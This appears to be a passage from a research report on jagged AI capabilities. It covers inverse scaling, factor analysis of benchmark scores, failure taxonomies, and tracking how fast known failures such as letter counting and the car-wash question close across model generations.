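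The evidence on fluid intelligence is mixed. With a helpful harness, GPT-6 Astra almost solved ARC-AGI-3, but it was well behind people on the interactive puzzles in *TuringSpace*. The Policy Lab's axis included neither test. General capability has risen faster than its earlier trend. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the general index, 5 points above the previous record. If the weaker skills improved as much, the Policy Lab's dates may be too late.

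### Skills that get worse

Some skills get worse as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for examples, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 entries. In one, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must answer a question using the new value. In another, the model must repeat a sentence containing a typo without correcting it. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. Larger models more often relied on what they had learned in training.

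Many of these trends reversed with scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested a model trained with about five times as much compute. As models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on those four recovered or levelled off. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier, distracting task, and larger ones learn to ignore it. However, the largest model often did no better than the smallest, so a recovery did not mean that the problem had gone.

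Newer models sometimes show the same pattern. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared larger and smaller versions of 19 open models that can read images. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% on fitting a missing piece into a picture, while one with 32 billion scored 62%. Thirteen types of question showed such reversals in at least three of the four model families.

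Most of these are dips rather than steady declines. In 87% of the affected cases, accuracy went both up and down as model size increased. Only about a third of the 375 differences were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that some forecasts got worse as models' general capability rose. The models had to forecast quantities that were growing ever faster and might suddenly stop growing, such as cases in an epidemic. In a simulated strategy game, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was +0.67 for forecasts of the near future and −0.42 for the distant future. In simulated epidemics, it was −0.62. When growth was steady instead of accelerating, more capable models were more accurate, even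 though the series still ended in a crash.

The likely reason is that more capable models recognize exponential growth and extend it too far. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but it still extended the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

The sign of this slope depends on the scoring. Merrill and colleagues' main measure penalizes forecasts by how far they miss, so a few very large errors count heavily. On yes-or-no questions about the same simulated games, the correlation was +0.45. The models in their study scored no higher than 155 on Epoch AI's index, well below the best models of late 2026. Given what happened to the prize tasks, the decline may not continue above that level.

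### Neglect or a real limit?

A slow slope may only show that developers have worked less on a skill. In the simplest case,

gain per year = effort per year × gain per unit of effort

A weak skill might gain 0.5 points a year because it is neglected, receiving half a unit of effort a year at 1 point per unit, or because it is difficult, receiving 5 units a year at 0.1 points per unit. If the developer adds 2 units of effort a year, the neglected skill will gain 2.5 points a year and the difficult one only 0.7.

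Some skills certainly get more effort than others. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through training, and that researchers may pick domains that are about to progress. Most evidence about techniques that let models reason before answering also comes from a few domains, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and researchers still need to test how far these techniques carry over to others, such as law.

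Even within software, AI may be far better at tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the time horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, on a broader mix of software tasks, was 12 hours. Ease of checking can't explain the whole difference, because the larger estimate was also for AI with a better harness and a budget comparable to a person's pay.

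Slow progress in self-driving is harder to explain by neglect, since Tesla has worked on it for years. But a car's software is a separate system with its own hardware and safety requirements, so its slow progress is little evidence of whether a language model's weak skills can catch up with its strong ones.

Records of training effort would help separate the two explanations. Developers could publish how many practice tasks and how much compute they used for each skill. Researchers could then compare gains per unit of effort instead of gains per year, and check whether the rate of improvement changed after work on a skill began. Epoch AI found that Claude models had long been weaker at mathematics than their general level would suggest, and that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of that level. Outsiders can't tell what that narrowing means without knowing whether Anthropic had started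 to train harder on mathematics.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take several copies of one open model, give each the same amount of extra training on a different skill, and test each copy on unfamiliar tasks that use its skill. If the weak skills gained as much as the strong ones, neglect would be the better explanation. If they gained much less, even with larger models and different training methods, the case for a lasting limit would be much stronger.

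## Do failures share a few causes or scatter?

Researchers find both shared causes and scattered failures, and which pattern stands out depends largely on the method. Scores on different benchmarks rise together so closely that one number captures most of the differences between models. But that number can't reveal a weakness that all models have. Studies that sort wrong answers find recurring kinds of failure, along with many failures that fit no group.

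### Why a shared cause would matter

Suppose a model miscounts objects in photographs, misreads clocks and fails to solve a drawn maze. If all three failures come from one weakness, such as losing track of positions in an image, that weakness is a deficit factor. Such clustering fits both views, as the comparison of predictions showed. It matters more whether the same deficit factor persists across model generations and still explains as many failures.

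Scattered failures would be evidence against AI capability suddenly evening out, but they wouldn't show whether the unevenness is temporary or lasting. The training data may have covered a few areas poorly, which more data would correct. Or there may be an endless supply of small, unrelated faults, in which case new failures would keep replacing the fixed ones.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) separates four things that discussions of failure often confuse: the wrong answers themselves, the categories researchers sort them into, the hidden faults that produce them, and the repairs available to developers. Nobody can observe the faults directly, so the categories serve as a rough substitute. But one repair often covers several categories, so developers may need fewer repairs than there are categories. For example, letting a model run Python code could reduce errors in arithmetic, counting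 and unit conversion.

### How to detect a shared cause

Suppose 20% of models fail one question and 20% fail another. If the failures are unrelated, we would expect 4% of models (20% × 20%) to fail both. If 16% fail both, the failures have a correlation of 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same models fail both questions. A correlation this high suggests that the failures share a cause.

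The common cause may only be that some models are bad at everything. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 are weak and fail each of two questions 90% of the time, while the other 80 fail each question 2.5% of the time. Overall, 20% of the models fail each question and about 16% fail both, even though failures are independent within the weak group and within the rest. A researcher therefore has to remove the effect of general ability before looking for more specific causes.

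Item response theory, a method from educational testing, does this for individual questions. It uses the same curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index but assigns a difficulty and slope to each question instead of each benchmark. If models fail two questions together more often than their general ability predicts, the questions may depend on a second ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a version in which each model has several abilities and each question has its own weights for them, as each benchmark does in the four-axis index.

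For whole benchmarks, researchers more often use principal component analysis. They first put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. The second captures as much as possible of the variation that remains, and so on. If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is

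share = r + (1 − r) / K

If four benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the first component explains 92.5% of the variance. If they are uncorrelated, it explains 25%, because all four components are equally large. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing a high average correlation.

In a small data set, chance alone can produce a large component. Parallel analysis checks for this by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real relationship between benchmarks, and repeating the calculation thousands of times. A component counts only if it is larger than the component of the same rank in, say, 95% of the shuffles. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives an example with nine models and six benchmarks. The second component had a size of 1.49, where 1 is the variation of a single benchmark. That passes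 Kaiser's rule, an older guideline that keeps any component larger than 1, but the component needed a size of 1.92 to beat 95% of the shuffles, so it could easily have been noise.

### One large component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The benchmarks that contribute most to this component have positive weights of similar size, so a model that does well on one of those benchmarks tends to do well on the others.

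The second component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest are no larger than noise. A model scores high on the second component if it is good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues, who used nearly the same data for their single-number scale, mention this pattern as a reason to develop versions of the scale with several dimensions.

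Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models. This can make models look more alike than they are, so the exact share may be inaccurate.

The analysis also does not explain why the first component is so large. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers do all of it at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

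In the deep world, though, weak skills would improve as a by-product of general progress, while in the contingent world a gap would close only if somebody funded work on it. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If its scores still followed general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI sees two difficulties with this test: outsiders don't know what was in the training data, and benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

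### How many factors are there?

Estimates of the number of factors range from one to eight. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's index has four axes, which were stable only after the lab added assumptions about how abilities are ordered.

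In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but sets aside the variation unique to each task. They chose the number of factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variation. They don't claim eight is the only correct number, and different tasks or a stricter rule could give another.

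The factors also don't match familiar subjects. Two question-answering tests fell under different factors, one for graduate-level reasoning and the other for finding evidence in long documents. Symbolic mathematics shared a factor with a test of faithful summaries, perhaps because both require exactness. *JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the groupings its item-level model learned only partly matched human subject categories. A researcher who sorts failures into "mathematics" and "language" could therefore separate failures that share a cause or group together failures that have different causes.

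### Is the general component getting weaker?

Krakauer assembled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the possible scores available. To see whether the general component had changed, he divided the models into four periods and compared those with complete scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
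|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The drop from 92% to 64% depends on a final figure from only four models. Krakauer could not run a parallel analysis on them because there were as many benchmarks as models. In a second calculation, he added the models one at a time in order of release, and the first component stayed above 90% throughout, ending at 93%.

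The two calculations disagree because the second pools old models with new ones. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but the correlation may vanish within one class. Similarly, recent models do better than early ones on every benchmark, so a pooled sample looks more one-dimensional than a sample from a single period.

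Krakauer also removed the upward trend in scores by measuring how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. On a set of five benchmarks, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so time alone does not explain why that component is so large. He attributes the decline since early 2024 to specialization, as developers turned to different designs, reasoning methods and tools.

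A ceiling effect could also lower correlations without any model specializing. When scores bunch near the maximum, chance errors make up more of the differences between models. The second component also failed the parallel analysis in every period where the analysis was possible.

His evidence for trade-offs beneath the general component is weaker than it looks. After removing that component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the first component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. The remainders for each model must then add up to roughly zero, so if some are positive, others have to be negative. With five benchmarks that vary equally, this alone gives an average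 correlation of −0.25, even if the models make no trade-offs.

Some individual pairs were far from −0.25. The remaining correlation was +0.59 between the hardest mathematics and science tests, and +0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. These pairs could reflect two narrower abilities, but 19 models is a small sample for estimating ten correlations.

### Does the component measure ability or size?

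Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns explains two classic checks for it. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should do so more strongly than either correlates with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If they don't, there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

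AI benchmarks pass the first check easily and the second only narrowly. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The correlations also depend on the range of models compared. One benchmark covers models from 2019 onwards, and almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a recent one.

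Kearns suspects that the dominant factor is often a proxy for model size. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the largest factor, comprehension, had a 0.70 correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so methods designed for human tests don't adjust for it.

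In Kearns's own statistical model, an AI model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities determine its scores, with some measurement error. This approach fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method. If the general component largely stands for size, it reflects larger models doing better on most things and does little to explain why any of them fails.

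### A weakness that every model shares

Correlations and components describe how models differ from one another. Jaggedness is about differences between skills within one model. These are separate questions, and a small invented example shows how far apart the answers can be:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Counting objects in a picture | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
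| Older model | 50 | 55 | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| Newer model | 70 | 75 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Newest model | 90 | 95 | 100 | 6 | 94 |

Every pair of skills has a correlation of exactly 1, so the first component explains 100% of the variation. But all three models are very bad at counting, and the gap between their best and worst skills is growing. A researcher who looked only at the 100% figure might miss this and conclude that AI has one general ability.

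The weakness disappears when the researcher subtracts each benchmark's average, which is the first step of the calculation. A counting score of 6 is low compared with 90 but high compared with the other models' counting scores. If all three models had scored 2, the counting scores would not have varied, and the researcher would have had to leave them out.

Three models that score between 88 and 90 on everything are nearly smooth, but the analysis will still find several components if their small differences follow no common pattern. So if the first component explains less of the variation than it used to, that doesn't mean jaggedness is increasing. One developer could have fixed a weakness that the others still had.

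*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports both a general factor, drawn from 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and striking weaknesses. Ten models also took tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. People who could see a record of their past moves scored 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5, which also had the full record, scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the pictures came with text.

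People therefore had trouble remembering their moves, while models had trouble using a record they were given. The human sample was only 11 people, but the effect of adding text doesn't depend on it. A general factor could reveal this weakness only if the benchmarks used to derive it included a test for it.

### Rating what each question demands

An alternative is to decide in advance which abilities matter and rate how much of each a question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. A rating of 0 means a question demands almost none of the ability, and a rating above 5 means it demands more than the highest level the scale describes. According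 to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales.

The researchers plot how often each model succeeds at every level of a demand. A model might answer nearly all the questions that need level 2 reasoning and few that need level 5. This helps explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason, since their questions may demand different levels of reasoning.

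The ratings also predict which questions a model will get right. To measure this, take one question the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong, and find the probability that the method gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly. Guessing would give 0.5. For 15 models, the ADeLe Team reports values between 0.78 and 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and between 0.73 and 0.85 on entirely new tasks.

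The team criticizes factor analysis because it needs a stable population, and the population of AI models changes every few months. It also needs a very diverse set of tests, which took psychologists decades to develop for people. If most models have an ability or most lack it, that ability explains little of the difference between them, so it never appears as a factor.

The belief that LLMs have only one to three underlying capabilities is compatible with the belief that they are jagged if "one factor" means only that models differ from one another in one main way, as they do in the invented example above. The ADeLe Team therefore goes too far in calling the two beliefs inconsistent.

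ADeLe is better suited to testing whether weaknesses persist, because it rates the demands of each test question, and those ratings don't change when new models arrive. If successive models kept failing at the same level of one demand while improving on the others, that would be good evidence of a lasting deficit factor. ADeLe would also reveal a weakness shared by every model.

The system can miss a weakness outside its 18 scales, and its first version covers only text, so it can't test whether visual failures have a common cause. Its ratings describe what a question requires, not why a model got it wrong. The 15 models are also old, with OpenAI's o1 among the most recent.

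Its ratings do show that a benchmark's name can be misleading. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with those they actually measure. Nine had no overlap, and the highest overlap was 40%, for SciBench. A factor that researchers call "reasoning" because it depends on reasoning benchmarks may therefore be something else.

### Sorting wrong answers by kind

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from wrong answers, using about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. A language model compared each wrong answer with correct ones, found the first major mistake and gave it a short label. It then grouped the labels into 17 categories. The most common was faulty logic, followed by leaving out something the question required.

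About 44% of the errors on three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning had a main cause other than reasoning, often a slip such as a wrong calculation, a miscount or a missing part of the answer. Two models can therefore fail the same hard question for different reasons, and failures on very different questions can have the same cause, but benchmark scores can't show either.

The figure of seventeen is partly a choice, however. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) took more than sixty named categories from 27 papers on AI agents and merged them into six. A coarser list makes failures look more clustered even when the models haven't changed.

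A more serious problem is that one failure can fit several categories. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) examined wrong answers to mathematics problems from twelve models in eleven languages. In one category, the model identifies an important detail but later leaves it out or uses it incorrectly. In another, it starts correctly but then makes a mistake that invalidates the later steps. About half of the failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one category.

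The software assigned each failure to the first category that fitted, so the result depended on the order in which it checked the categories. The share of failures in the ignored-detail category ranged from 26% to 76% across the possible orders. Swapping the first two checks changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models.

Beesetty also asked native speakers to judge some of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the software on whether an answer was right, but hardly better than chance on whether the model had ignored a detail. Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. When the same judging model received the instructions written for people, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two groups of people agreed with each other at 0.66. So failure categories can be reliable,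 but researchers need to check that they are before comparing models. Some apparent failures came from translation errors, which had removed an essential clause from the Bengali and Chinese versions of one problem.

### Do the same weaknesses persist?

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of failure across model generations. Its system writes new questions, some on unexplored topics and some that slightly vary a question the model has just failed. It checks the answers with web searches and code. It then describes each failure and groups similar descriptions, without fixing the number of groups in advance.

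Across five models, between 32% and 50% of failure cases belonged to no group, while the rest fell into groups. The ungrouped cases may be isolated faults, or the search may have found too few similar ones to form a group. The grouping also depends on how researchers collect failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on existing benchmarks formed two large groups, while those found by ProbeLLM formed eleven small ones.

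The number of groups fell steadily across four OpenAI models. The last column below is calculated from the published error rates, assuming the study's usual 100 questions on each of four benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Error rate | Groups of failures | Groups per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 | 4.2 |
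| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 | 4.4 |

The remaining failures don't seem to be narrowing to one or two causes. Huang and colleagues take the fall from 16 groups to 5 as a sign that newer models are eliminating whole categories of failure. But fewer failures naturally form fewer groups, and the number of groups per 100 failures has hardly changed since GPT-4o mini. Among the small Mistral models, it rose from 5 to 7 between 2023 and 2025.

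Huang and colleagues link failures in successive models when their descriptions are similar, and several groups seem to persist from one version to the next. Others are new and very specialized, such as one for GPT-5.2 about a detail of spectroscopy. The links are only suggestive, because failures on the same subject can have similar descriptions but different causes. Most people would also fail a question about spectroscopy, so models would become less jagged if their failures were limited to such topics.

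Repairs give more direct evidence, because if training on one kind of failure also removes another, the two probably share a cause. Huang and colleagues trained two models on small sets of discovered failures, mixed with questions the models had answered correctly. The models improved on other error-prone questions, with the gains levelling off after 150 to 200 examples. Their scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. But the training mixed many kinds of failure, so the experiment can't show which of them share a cause.

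Matched tests can isolate a particular weakness. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues set the same kind of algebra problem in words and in pictures, and the gap between scores on the two versions almost disappeared over three generations of Gemini's Pro models. The box-searching test suggests a similar change. Using pictures alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy version, with scores that varied widely across three identical runs, while Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 each time. On the hard version, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.79, but its scores varied between runs.

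Two quite different tests thus point to the same weakness, which shrank in both. The transient view predicts this for a deficit factor, but the evidence comes from only one model family. It also doesn't show whether the improvement came with general progress or because Google had trained its models specifically to read pictures.

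## How fast do newly found failures close when nobody targets them?

There is too little data to estimate a reliable rate. The best evidence comes from a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, which went viral in February 2026. A software company tested the question on models trained before then. Some developers' newer models passed where their older ones had failed, but OpenAI's newer models did worse than GPT-5. Older examples such as letter counting are weaker evidence of untargeted progress, because at least one developer worked on them directly.

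### Keeping a log

An easy-task failure is a task that most people do easily and a frontier model gets wrong. The test is to log each failure when somebody finds it, give the same task to every later model generation, and record when the failure closes. Each entry needs the exact wording, the date, the model, its settings and harness, and a rule for what counts as closed.

The rule of ten correct answers out of ten matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) found that 11 models answered correctly on a single run, but only 5 did so on all of ten further runs. Sonar passed once and then failed ten times in a row. GLM-4.7 failed once and then passed six times out of ten, so a log of single runs could have recorded a closure through regression to the mean, when the model had not changed. The rule avoids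 most false closures, since a model that is right 70% of the time has only a 3% chance of meeting it.

A log should also record failures that reopen. Benchmarks that are rerun on new models, such as SimpleBench (trick questions about everyday situations) or tests of reading clock faces, can supply this data only if researchers publish results for each item. If a score rises from 40 to 60 out of 100, 20 failures may have closed, or 30 may have closed while the new model got 10 items wrong that the old one got right.

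### Estimating how many failures stay open

Suppose a log starts with 20 failures. In the next generation 8 close, leaving 12, or 60%. Developers then deliberately fix 2 of the 12, so those two can no longer show what happens without a targeted fix, and they drop out. Of the remaining 10, the following generation closes 5, or half. The estimated share still open is

0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

Medical researchers use the same calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, when patients leave a trial early. In general,

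share still open = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

where n is the number of failures still open and untouched just before a generation, and d is the number that close in it. Plotting the result after each generation gives a survival curve. The transient view predicts a steep curve and the lasting view a flatter one.

The method counts the two fixed failures for as long as they are informative, since they did survive the first generation. Excluding them from the start would give 5 out of 18, or 28%. After they drop out, the method in effect assumes that they would have closed at the same rate as the others, which would leave one of the two still open and make the total 6 out of 20.

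That assumption may be wrong, because developers don't choose what to fix at random. They fix the most visible failures, which may be visible because they have lasted long enough to become well known. The true share is 35% (7 out of 20) if both fixed failures would otherwise have stayed open, and 25% if both would have closed anyway. The range widens as developers fix more failures. If they had fixed 8 of the 12, and 2 of the other 4 had then closed, the estimate would still be 30%, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

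Chance adds about the same amount of uncertainty. With only 20 failures, the usual 95% interval around 30% runs from about 9% to 51%, and it would be wider if several failures shared a cause and closed at the same time.

### Telling a patch from general improvement

Before dropping a failure from the log, a researcher has to find out whether somebody fixed it deliberately. The simplest check is to test unpublished variants of the question. Suppose an old model passes both the famous question and its variants 10% of the time, and its successor passes the famous question every time and the variants 40% of the time. The successor has improved by 30 points in general and by a further 60 on the famous wording alone. Those extra 60 points come from a patch for that wording, so the failure is still open. The developer may not have intended the patch, since discussions of a famous question can end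 up in the training data.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format written in code. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argues that he would catch a developer who trained for this prompt, because he would also ask for other animals on other vehicles. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran this test systematically with eight animals, six vehicles and seven models. Each model drew each combination three times, and another model rated the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5.

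The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations, but it may simply be hard to draw. Castillo therefore estimated

score = developer + combination + that developer's extra score for pelicans, bicycles or the pair

The combination term accounts for how hard each picture is. No developer had a statistically significant extra score for the exact pair. The largest extra score was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, with a margin of error of about 0.6, so the test would have missed a small boost. The test also compares each developer with the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained on the prompt equally, the combination term would have absorbed the effect.

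Testing variants also can't detect a broad targeted fix. A developer that trains a model on SVG drawings in general, as Castillo notes Google openly does, will improve its results on all 48 combinations. To rule this out, a researcher can test the same skill in a quite different setting, search the training data if the developer has published it, or check what the developer has disclosed.

Anthropic's system prompt, the standing instructions for its Claude chatbot, is an unusually clear disclosure of targeted fixes. The May 2025 prompt quoted by Willison (2025) included instructions to number each letter when counting letters, and to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering in case the user had changed one. Breunig (2025) found that the letter-counting instruction was gone from the prompt for Claude 4, yet the model still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. He infers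 that Anthropic had moved the fix into training, which is plausible, although general improvement could have had the same effect. The puzzle instruction is harder to record in a log of failures because it could affect dozens of them at once.

### Letter counting

The question "How many Rs are in strawberry?" became famous because large models kept answering two. The usual explanation is that a language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of several letters. GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has to learn the spelling of each chunk separately. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) counts 22 different tokens across variants of the word that differ in capitalization or punctuation.

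Different studies have used different words and tasks, so their scores don't form a single series:

| Study | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) | GPT-4o | Miscounted letters in 17% of words |
| Same study | Four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters | Miscounted letters in 63% to 74% of words |
| *CharBench* (2025) | GPT-4o | 70.7% correct on average over four tasks about letters |
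| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) | Small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Close to the 33% expected from guessing |
| *SyntaxBench* (2026) | gpt-oss-20b | 97.2% correct on counting characters |

The last row suggests that even a fairly small model can now count letters well. But the same model scored 6.8% on another *SyntaxBench* task, index_to_span, which involves positions in a string. *CharBench* found in 2025 that finding a letter's position was harder than counting letters. The neon-sign question in Kelly and colleagues' exam, which models from several developers got wrong, tests a similar skill in a picture. The well-known letter-counting failure has mostly closed, while a related one remains in at least some models. A targeted fix would produce this pattern, but it could also occur without one if counting is easier.

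An experiment by Rabe and colleagues shows that testing only the well-known "strawberry" question can make a failure look closed when it isn't. They trained a small model whose tokens carried information about their spelling. It answered the strawberry question correctly, while an otherwise identical model without the spelling information answered two. Yet on 2,450 other counting questions, the model with spelling information scored only 27.4%, compared with 12.6% for the other model. It correctly named the letter at a given position 16.2% of the time, compared with 10.3%, and neither model could spell a single word backwards.

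The survival curve should stop including the Claude family's letter-counting results by early 2025 at the latest, because Anthropic was by then giving its models explicit instructions about the task.

### Decimals and irrelevant details

Karpathy's example of comparing 9.11 with 9.9 dates from July 2024. In early 2025, Colin Fraser complained about how Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled a similar pair, .9 and .11. Individual exchanges like these can't give a success rate, let alone one for each model generation.

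A useful retest would need many new pairs of numbers in several settings, such as prices and lengths. It should also include software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. A model that had only learned to prefer the number with fewer digits would get the prices right but the versions wrong.

GSM-Symbolic, a study by researchers at Apple, is a better-designed test of how irrelevant details affect models on arithmetic problems. It took problems from GSM-8K and added sentences that don't change the answer. In an example Mitchell gives in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, and a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Mitchell reports that all the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

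People might make the same mistake, because every number in a school problem usually matters and a reader may take the remark about size as a hint that the small kiwis don't count. Without human scores on the altered problems, we can't say how much of the drop is a weakness peculiar to AI. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that a model can't reason, since it may misunderstand the question and then do the arithmetic correctly.

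Later improvement would also be ambiguous, because a model trained to ignore any odd detail would pass every kiwi problem. To catch this, a researcher could add a version in which the detail matters, for example because a shop refuses to buy small kiwis. A model that had learned to judge relevance would subtract five only in the new version.

### Should I walk or drive?

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin wrote that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all told him to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

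Wunderlich's results appeared on the website of the company Opper four days after the post. That was too soon for a developer to have trained a new model on the question, so differences between older and newer models can't come from a patch for it. Testing old models on a new question gives data on several generations at once. The table shows correct answers out of ten for developers with at least two generations in the test.

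| Developer | Correct answers out of 10, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0; GPT-4.1: 0; GPT-5: 7; GPT-5.1: 0; GPT-5.2: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 0; Claude Opus 4.6: 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4; Gemini 3 Pro: 10 |
| xAI | Grok-3: 0; Grok-4: 10; Grok-4-1 Reasoning: 8 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Instruct: 0; Kimi K2 Thinking: 2; Kimi K2.5: 5 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7: 6; GLM-5: 8 |
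| DeepSeek | DeepSeek v3.1: 0; DeepSeek v3.2: 1 |

Failures do close without a targeted fix, sometimes in a single generation, but they can also reopen. OpenAI's fall from 7 to 0 is too large to blame on chance, though the small differences for xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek could be luck. General capability doesn't explain all the results, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and cheaper model, got 10 out of 10 while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 4.

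The question is harder for people than it looks. Wunderlich also reports answers from 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% chose to drive. That is better than 46 of the 53 models and about the same as GPT-5.

### Retests since February 2026

Once the question became famous, a correct answer was weaker evidence of general improvement. In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving.

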